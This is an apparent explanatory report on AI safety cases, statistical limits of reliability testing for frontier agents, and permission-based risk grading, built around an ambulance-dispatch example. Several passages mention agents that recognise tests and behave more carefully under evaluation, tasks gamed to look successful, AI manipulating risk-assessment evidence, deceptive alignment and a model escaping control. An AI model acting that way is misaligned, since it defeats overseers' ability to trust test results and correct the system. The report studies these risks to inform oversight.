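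Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Its published position is that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. In the original safety case, Google DeepMind lists several objections to its own argument and maintains that the argument will still hold in the near future. The reviewers praised the safety case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing frontier models. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, so some of the missing documents are less of a fault if it was only a research exercise.

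### What safety engineering could add

In their March 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues ask what AI developers have borrowed from safety engineering. They argue that the track record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which advocates of AI safety cases usually cite, supports using them for AI only if developers also adopt the methods that made them work.

The most important of these is a risk assessment that comes before the argument. Developers would identify hazards and the events they could lead to, assess and control the risks, decide how much risk is acceptable, and record the results. The safety case would then explain why the remaining risk is low enough. In this order, Google DeepMind would have had to define severe harm and describe the deployment before designing a test for stealth.

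Feakins and colleagues would also collect evidence from much earlier in development. A developer worried about chemical weapons could change the training data or the later stages of training, in addition to testing the finished model. Before adopting a new design, managers could ask whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Some AI researchers have proposed separate safety cases for separate stages, such as initial training. Feakins and colleagues object that decisions at one stage affect the risks at another, so separate cases could hide these interactions.

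They also want developers to explain how each piece of evidence supports its claim. One published template links test evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but a reader needs to know why success on those tests would rule out such attacks elsewhere. They also dispute a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think a careful organisation is more necessary when a model is more capable and less transparent.

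The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for encouraging bad reasoning, and would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues share part of this worry, and use the engineers' term "paper safety" for cases that people write to approve decisions they have already made. They think a proper safety case involves gathering evidence throughout development, which would answer much of Greenblatt's objection. But a company racing to release a model may not write that kind of case.

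Moving from abilities to hazards is also hard. The paper's case study has two "hazardous events". One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The other is a model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are still abilities. An event would be someone using those capabilities to make a weapon, and the likelihood of that depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards surround it. A developer can analyse access and safeguards in detail only if it knows the deployment, and it knows its own deployment best.

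### AI research inside the laboratories

Anthropic, like other frontier developers, uses its models to build their successors. In an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, it disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. It based that estimate on ratings by its own models.

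This work is hard to place on either scale. A research agent that writes code and runs experiments can't directly injure anyone, and when it fails, the usual loss is some computing time and a few hours of a researcher's work. Suppose, though, that an agent prepares training examples for a monitor meant to block dangerous actions, but mislabels one kind of dangerous action as harmless. The monitor learns to let those actions through. If the company then uses the monitor on its next model, and customers give that model access to their systems, the labeling mistake could lead to somebody getting hurt a year later.

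The research task would look like a success throughout. The agent delivered the examples on time, and the monitor passed its tests if they used the same labels. A mission grade based on finished tasks would therefore miss the problem, but one based on the research's purpose, which includes building a working monitor, would catch it in principle. A physical-harm grade would catch it only if the analysts traced the effects through the monitor, the next model and the customers' systems.

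A coding agent that helps write a safety monitor resembles Knight's structural analysis program, whose errors can end up in a bridge. The agent would fall under usage level B in TR 5469, which covers AI that people use only while building a system. EASA would require little of such a tool if someone independently and fully verified its output, but an AI laboratory can meet that condition only if people can still do the verification. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day checking code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours a day to check 45 times as much with the same care.

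Models can do some of the checking, but if the same model wrote the code, one misunderstanding may affect both the code and the check, much as one fault affected both guidance units on Ariane 501. Models already check safety documents as well as code: Anthropic's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Such a review can find mistakes that people missed, but Claude's approval would be weak evidence against a flaw that it shares with the models under assessment. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. An honest error in the evidence could also mislead the assessors.

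Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first is that its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods would normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, twice the rate would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

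Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had crossed this line, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had shown. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concludes with some uncertainty that the model has not crossed it. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a model and the other the company's research as a whole, but this is a strange result for a framework that grades models.

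The outside group METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report and much other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such disagreement is likely when the measure is a rate of progress, because someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without the AI.

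If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, look for signs of tampering by people or AI, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. These measures apply to how the company uses its models, although the threshold is mostly about how much the models can do. Complete records could also help staff trace an ordinary mistake, such as the mislabelled examples, back to its source, but they would be less help in noticing the mistake unless somebody knew what to look for.

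### What should trigger outside checks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants law to require some of these checks. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that regulators should test them and block or withdraw those that are unsafe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes five principles for American legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

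| Proposal | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment by the developer | Starting to train a new frontier model, or to use one internally |
| Testing by government agencies or outside bodies they license | A model's status as a frontier model |
| Evaluators inside the company with "roughly employee-like access" | The company's status as a frontier developer |
| A wait before a model helps improve later models | Significantly greater capabilities |
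| Limits on the pace of progress | The rate at which capabilities advance across the industry |

None of these triggers depends on how customers use a model. Two of them cover the laboratories' own research, which most product rules would miss. An assessment at the start of internal use would come before the model had written much of its successor's code, and embedded evaluators could see how much of the checking humans still did. Developers would also have to disclose serious incidents.

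The comparison with aircraft suggests broader testing than Amodei proposes. Aviation regulators require evidence that an aircraft's software works, because an ordinary software error can cause a crash. His tests would concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other major threats to national security. A model could pass them all and still be too unreliable to dispatch ambulances. That narrower focus may be reasonable for tests of the model itself, but somebody else would then have to check the dispatch system.

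According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic had earlier shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Like SB 53, the draft puts deaths and financial damage in the same category and leaves out most ordinary mistakes, however costly.

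Anthropic has begun to apply the proposed waiting period to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that each new model that "advances the frontier" will wait 14 days before it helps with research to make later models more capable. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The 14-day wait gives staff some time to look for dangerous behaviour before a model starts this research. It offers less protection against mistakes the model makes after it starts, since these can take months to surface, as the flaw behind the CrowdStrike outage did.

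## Can testing show that a frontier agent is reliable enough?

Before an ambulance service lets an agent send out crews, it needs to know how often the agent will make a dangerous mistake. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 tasks and, with a lot of work, one in 10,000. No realistic amount of testing can support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the target for the most critical aircraft systems. Most published figures on agents measure how often they succeed at hard tasks, which is a poor guide to how often they fail at easy ones.

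### Task length at 50% and 80% success

The best-known figure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

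P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures make the slope b about 0.8. If the curve held further out, GPT-5 would reach 99% success on tasks that take a person 29 seconds, and 99.99% on tasks that take a tenth of a second. Hardly any real work is that short, so the curve is no guide to rare failures. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

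METR's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure more recent agents. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

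The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

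Agents do less well on the work that companies give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), these agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with benchmarks. Scores on a broad benchmark index imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make the internal figure about 12 minutes. The gap is 33-fold when Naam compares the same models, and part of it may come from internal tasks that were impossible.

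Two results from late 2026 also indicate that real work is harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, grades changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models Anthropic compared.

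None of this proves that a frontier model would be bad at dispatch. A model that fails half of FrontierCode might choose the nearest free ambulance correctly almost every time, but finding out requires testing it on dispatch.

### The same task several times

An average can hide how an agent's failures are distributed. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If the agent always fails a task, its owner can give that task to someone else. Tasks with mixed results are more troublesome because one success doesn't mean that the next trial will succeed.

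Researchers measure an agent's reliability by repeating each task. Pass@k counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, while pass^k counts it only if the agent succeeds every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% on all three. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts.

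If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real attempts often aren't independent. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row for an agent that succeeded in eight of ten runs. That estimate is correctly calculated from the ten runs, but ten runs are too few to make it precise.

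*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of the subject, tested 15 models from the previous two years and ran each task five times. It scores consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. Models had become much more accurate over the two years but only slightly more reliable. Merely rewording an instruction still made many of them perform worse, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

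Safety results were better. The newest models broke the rules of a simulated customer service job much less often than older ones, and most violations were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues still leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Suppose two dispatch agents each handle 999 of 1,000 calls correctly, but one agent's errors delay a crew by a minute and the other's send it to the wrong town. They have the same average, and both would probably get through a 200-call test without an error.

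### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose an agent completes n test tasks without a dangerous error. If its true error rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester may have been lucky, so the useful question is how high p could be before that much luck becomes implausible. Setting the chance at 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

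p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would have been less than 1 in 20.

| Failure rate to support | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tasks | 300 tasks |
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks |
| 1 in a million tasks | 3 million tasks |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

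Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, or 34 years for ten thousand copies running side by side. A single error also lengthens the test. One error in 30,000 tasks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300, and the tester would need roughly 47,400 tasks in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

Every test task also needs a correct answer to grade against. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. If even one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the test can't support a failure rate of one in 10,000 unless someone checks the results by hand.

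### The 1993 arguments

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a 1993 paper by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, explains why testing can't establish the failure rates that engineers want for aircraft software. If a program has run for t hours without failing, someone who started with no strong opinion about its reliability should put the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing at about t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for 10,000 more, and about one chance in 100,000 of running for a billion more.

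Littlewood and Strigini then consider other evidence, such as good development methods, experience with similar products and the record of finding and fixing faults. All of it helps, but they conclude that none of it comes close to demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Fixing faults, for example, brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often turn up first.

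Engineers can have stronger prior evidence about a small program than about a frontier model. Suppose they are 90% sure that a small program has no dangerous fault, and think that any such fault would appear once in 1,000 tasks. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the fault would appear only once in a million tasks, the same tests leave the chance at almost 10%. Confidence that there are no rare faults therefore has to come from other evidence, such as inspecting the program line by line or even proving things about it. Nobody can do that for a frontier model, and nobody would start out 90% sure that it had no dangerous faults.

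Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and showed that developers can't avoid the problem by testing two programs separately and multiplying their failure rates. If each program fails once in 30,000 tasks, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in 900 million, but this assumes that the programs fail independently. Experiments had shown that programmers working separately can write programs that fail on the same inputs. To confirm a joint failure rate that low, a tester would need about as many tests as for one program with the same rate.

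Operating history comes from real conditions, but it accumulates slowly for machines like aircraft, and the first passengers fly before there is any. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to reach three billion hours.

### 500 acne patients in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Oversight decreases in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

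If the first 100 cases contained no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 3%, or one patient in 33. After 500 cases without an error, it would be 0.6%, or one in 167. An error rate at that limit would mean 600 wrong prescriptions if Nolla later treated 100,000 people. The true rate might be much lower, but 500 cases can't show that. If the weekly samples of 50 cases also contained no errors for a year, the total would reach 3,100 cases and the limit would fall to about 0.1%.

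These figures assume that the physician spots every error. If the physician notices only four errors in five, the limit after 500 cases rises to 0.75%. The overall rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the system does badly. Suppose one patient in 50 takes another medicine that makes the usual treatment unsuitable. The 500 cases would include about ten such patients, and even if the system made no errors on those ten, the limit for this group would be 26%.

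Besides the low error rate, the pilot has a second safeguard: the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so a wrong choice is likely to do limited harm. The same 500 cases without an error would be a very weak reason to let an AI system prescribe blood thinners.

### Why the limit is too generous for AI

The 3/n limit is valid only if the test tasks are independent, the test tasks resemble future ones, and the system stays the same. All three conditions are doubtful for frontier agents.

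An ambulance service can test its agent on last year's calls, but next year might include a heatwave, a new hospital or a surge in callers who speak a language that is rare in the old records. Even thirty thousand calls from quiet weekdays are little help in predicting how the agent will perform on New Year's Eve. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

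Model updates are a problem even if the calls never change. Strictly, the count of clean tests goes back to zero when the supplier replaces the model. The old results are still some evidence if the new model resembles the old one, but Rabanser and colleagues found that greater accuracy didn't reliably bring greater consistency. A service that checked 1,000 test dispatches a week would need 30 weeks to reach 30,000, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

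Repeated runs of one task are not independent tests. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios 30 times each and sees no failures. If the result depends entirely on the scenario, those runs amount to only 1,000 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% instead of 0.01%. Similarly, a model with no violations in five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks would have an upper limit of 2.3% if all 130 runs counted as separate tests, and 11% if only the 26 tasks did. The right limit is probably somewhere between the two.

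Copies of an agent behave alike in use as well as in testing, so an odd address format that confuses one copy will probably confuse the others. Failures can therefore happen all at once, as they did with CrowdStrike's file. The average failure rate may be no higher, but an ambulance service can cope much better with one misdirected crew a day for a year than with 365 on a single morning.

The hardest problem to correct is that an agent may behave differently in tests than at work. UK AISI is not sure that the newer Claude models behave the same way in both. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and takes special care in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 failure-free tests would then show how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, more tests wouldn't help. Testers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know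 how many tests a model recognises, and the model may not mention it when it recognises one.

Real work gives better evidence on this point. The agent could propose a crew for each live call while human dispatchers made the decisions, and the service could compare its proposals with theirs. The agent would then have fewer ways to tell the trial from the job. The trial would still leave out the effects of the agent's own decisions, such as a district left without ambulances because the agent had sent them all elsewhere.

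### A million tasks a day

If an agent fails one task in 10,000, a person who gives it ten tasks a day will see a failure about once every three years. Most people would be happy with that. Across a million tasks a day, the same rate produces 100 failures daily, and if one failure in 100 is serious, there will be about one serious failure a day. Keeping serious failures to one a year would mean no more than one in 365 million tasks. Showing that in advance would take about 1.1 billion tests without a serious failure.

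Use on this scale produces evidence quickly. A service that handles a million tasks a day completes 30,000 in 43 minutes and three million in three days. This is a reasonable way to learn about mistakes that users notice and can undo, such as a broken spreadsheet formula, especially if the developer starts with a few users. Learning about potentially fatal mistakes this way would mean using customers as test subjects. A lack of reported failures also counts as evidence only if somebody checks the results, because a gamed task looks like a success.

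### Mission claims and safety claims

The amount of test evidence needed depends on how rare the failure has to be and whether there is a second try, and it is calculated the same way for a lost spacecraft and a dead patient. Many mission claims require only modest reliability. If an ambulance service wants its monthly reports to be right 99 times in 100, 300 clean test reports are enough, and a manager can correct a bad one later. But a $125 million probe has only one chance to arrive at Mars, so a claim about its navigation software may be as hard to support as any safety claim.

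Once the tolerable failure rate is much below one in 10,000, most of the confidence has to come from outside the model, whether the loss is a failed task or an injury. Suppose a dispatch agent may send a crew to the wrong place no more than once in a million calls. Showing this by testing the agent alone would take three million calls without an error. Engineers could instead add a small separate program that compares the agent's destination with the location of the caller's phone, blocks any mismatch and passes the call to a person. If the agent handled 30,000 test calls without an error, that would support an error rate of one in 10,000. If the checking program caught all of 300 deliberately wrong destinations, that would support a miss rate of one in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million from 30,300 tests. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the confidence that both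 hold is about 90%.

The multiplication works only if the agent's real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones. It fails if both programs read the same wrong location from the call record. Engineers can look for such weaknesses in the checking program because it is small enough to inspect.

This kind of protection helps the mission less. Blocking a bad dispatch keeps the crew from going to the wrong place, but no ambulance is sent until a person takes over. If the program also blocks 2% of correct dispatches, a service that handles 2,000 calls a day needs staff for 40 extra calls a day. Delay is dangerous in dispatch, so the safety claim also depends on those staff.

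## Would it be better to grade what an agent is allowed to do?

A program that blocks mismatched addresses takes away some of a dispatch agent's power to act on its mistakes, though it doesn't make the agent more accurate. Several schemes grade that power directly, by what a system can do without approval and whether people can undo it afterwards. This suits organisations that use AI agents, because they set the permissions themselves and can look them up, while they can only estimate how often the model will be wrong. But a list of permissions doesn't show how serious a mistake would be, and most of these schemes grade that too.

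### Software control categories

The main precedent is MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard whose severity table puts deaths beside dollar losses. The standard's drafters thought that the probability of a single software function failing was "difficult at best" to determine, so for software, engineers use a control category instead. It describes how far the program acts on its own. Together with severity, it gives an index from 1, the strictest, to 5:

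| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts alone, with no chance to intervene before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Acts alone, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Needs a person or another system to complete its commands, and has redundant safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
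| 4. Informs an operator, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or tests. A program's degree of control affects its index most when an accident would be serious. When the harm would be negligible, a program that acts alone gets the same index as one that only informs an operator.

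*MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the software rules (Smith, 2012), starts the procedure from a hazard that engineers have already identified. The logic of these military rules also applies to an ambulance dispatch agent, where the hazard could be sending a crew to the wrong town for an urgent call. The patient could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If the agent acts alone and nobody can catch the error in time, the agent belongs in category 1 and gets index 1.

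Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, but a neural network's code reveals almost nothing about what the model has learned. If developers leave a required task unfinished at this index, the project must record the risk as high. Its manager then decides whether to pay for the work, which may not be an option for a frontier model, or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts the risk.

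Adding the location check would move the agent to category 2, but the index would stay at 1. To reach index 2, a dispatcher would have to complete each command, and the system would also need redundant, independent safeguards for every hazardous condition. A dispatcher's approval is a procedure, and the standard ranks procedures and training among the least effective protections. It advises against relying on them alone where an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

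The standard, amended in September 2023, is still active, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Its process covers hazards from AI and autonomy, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. A presentation hosted by NDIA, a defence industry association, describes a working group that will recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or rely partly on outside standards.

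### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs, and the agent acts on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
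| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it fails or reaches a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has activity logs and an off switch |

These levels describe an agent without setting any requirements. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts them and calls for more rigorous governance as the level rises.

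An agent's level of autonomy isn't enough to determine how much governance it needs. Feng and colleagues give Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, as one example of level 5, but an agent that dispatched ambulances without supervision would also be at level 5. The off switch would also help less in a dispatch room, because emergency calls would keep coming after someone used it. Feng and colleagues leave open what should happen at that point.

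### Singapore's framework and reversibility

Singapore's government launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. It separates an agent's authority, the range of actions its tools and permissions make possible, from its autonomy, how freely it decides what to do. A software agent that can search and read any file but can't change one has plenty of autonomy and little authority. If it can change files but needs a person's approval at every step, it has more authority and less autonomy.

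IMDA then separates the factors that worsen a failure's impact (write access, irreversible actions and work with little tolerance for error) from those that make a failure more likely (autonomy and complicated tasks). So Singapore's scheme already considers consequences, though it has no matrix that turns these factors into a grade. Organisations are supposed to limit the agent's tools, require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk.

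Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, made its own grades. It scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request without an engineer |
| 30% | Repairs to failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault, then wait for an engineer's approval |
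| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The agent does a large share of the work and is barred from the actions most likely to do lasting damage. This seems sensible, except that the lowest tier also includes requests for access, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, an engineer can withdraw it, but that person will still know what was in any confidential file they read.

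Reversibility therefore depends on what people are trying to get back, and how soon they need it. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance from the wrong town and correct the record, but the patient can't get back the lost 20 minutes. Financial losses are often easier to reverse than injuries, so a grade for reversibility will capture some of the difference between mission failure and physical harm. It won't capture all of it, because some mission failures, such as a probe overshooting Mars, are as permanent as the loss of an eye.

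### Influence and consequence at the FDA

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that companies using AI to produce evidence about drugs rate two things independently (*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, 2025). Model influence is how much the AI's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be.

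In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because it alone determines who leaves. The consequence is also high because someone could have the reaction far from treatment. Together, these ratings make the model high-risk, even though it only sorts people into two groups.

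In the other example, an AI system checks photographs of vials for the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the system's influence low and its overall risk medium. This may give the sampling too much credit. If one vial in a batch of 10,000 is underfilled and staff measure 100, they have a 1% chance of finding it. Sampling is a good way to catch a system that misreads every vial, but not one that occasionally misses a bad vial.

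The rating determines how much evidence a company needs. The FDA may ask for minimal information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may want full details of the model, its data, training and evaluation, and stricter performance targets. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, and the FDA had marked it as not for implementation.

### One dispatch agent, three sets of permissions

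The effect of authority is easiest to see when nothing else changes. Take one dispatch agent, handling the same calls with the same model, and suppose the ambulance service can tolerate one wrong dispatch in 100,000 calls. Let T be that tolerable rate and m the share of the agent's mistakes that nobody stops. The agent's own error rate, e, then has to satisfy

e ≤ T / m

The table uses invented values of m. The last column gives the number of error-free tests needed to support the claim with 95% confidence:

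| Permissions | Mistakes that get through (m) | Highest acceptable error rate (e) | Error-free tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only: the agent suggests a crew, and a dispatcher chooses one | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Act with approval: the agent chooses a crew, and a dispatcher confirms | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Act alone: the agent sends the crew, and nobody can correct the error in time | All | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

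The worst outcome in every row is a patient's death, yet the agent that acts alone needs 50 times as much testing as the one that only makes suggestions.

MIL-STD-882E could give a read-only dispatch agent and one that needs approval the same index. Its category 3 can include both information that people use for safety-critical decisions and commands that a person must complete, provided there are redundant safeguards in each case. The standard gives less credit for a human decision, which is reasonable if nobody has measured m.

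### When approval becomes routine

The values of m in the table assume that dispatchers pay attention. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, warns of automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. Feng and colleagues likewise ask how designers of level 4 agents can prevent "meaningless approvals". The problem will probably get worse as agents improve, because approvers will see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them.

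Workload also matters. If one dispatcher at a time had to approve 2,000 calls in 24 hours, each call would get 43 seconds, with no breaks. Once approval became automatic, an agent that made one error in 20,000 calls would cause five times the tolerable number of wrong dispatches.

IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that people are approving the agent's decisions without checking them, but it may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. At one error in 20,000 calls, a service with 2,000 calls a day would have about one mistake every ten days. A dispatcher who caught every mistake would then have nearly the same override rate as one who caught none.

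A better test is to plant errors. If dispatchers catch all of 15 planted errors, the service can be fairly confident that they miss no more than one in five. To show that they miss no more than one in 50, they would have to catch all of about 150. The service would have to repeat the test, because a dispatcher's result in the first week with the agent is weak evidence of how they will do in the sixth month. It would also need a way to stop a planted error from sending a real ambulance to the wrong place.

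Recent incidents give some evidence for both views of human oversight. The maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test was alert, but the code came from a stranger, and there had been no months of good results to encourage trust. The Optus upgrade in September 2025 is closer to routine approval, since it came after six others and nobody followed up on what was new about it. In that case people were reviewing other people's work, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Neither case gives a value for m, which each organisation would have to measure for its own reviewers.

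### When permissions grow

A grade based on an agent's authority is accurate only until somebody changes its permissions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval for riskier actions. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command (a direct instruction to the computer) can be permanent for a project or command, so a single approval may let the agent run that command unsupervised from then on. CodeBuddy can require approval again if a later version of the command looks suspicious, but that safeguard depends on Tencent's software detecting the difference.

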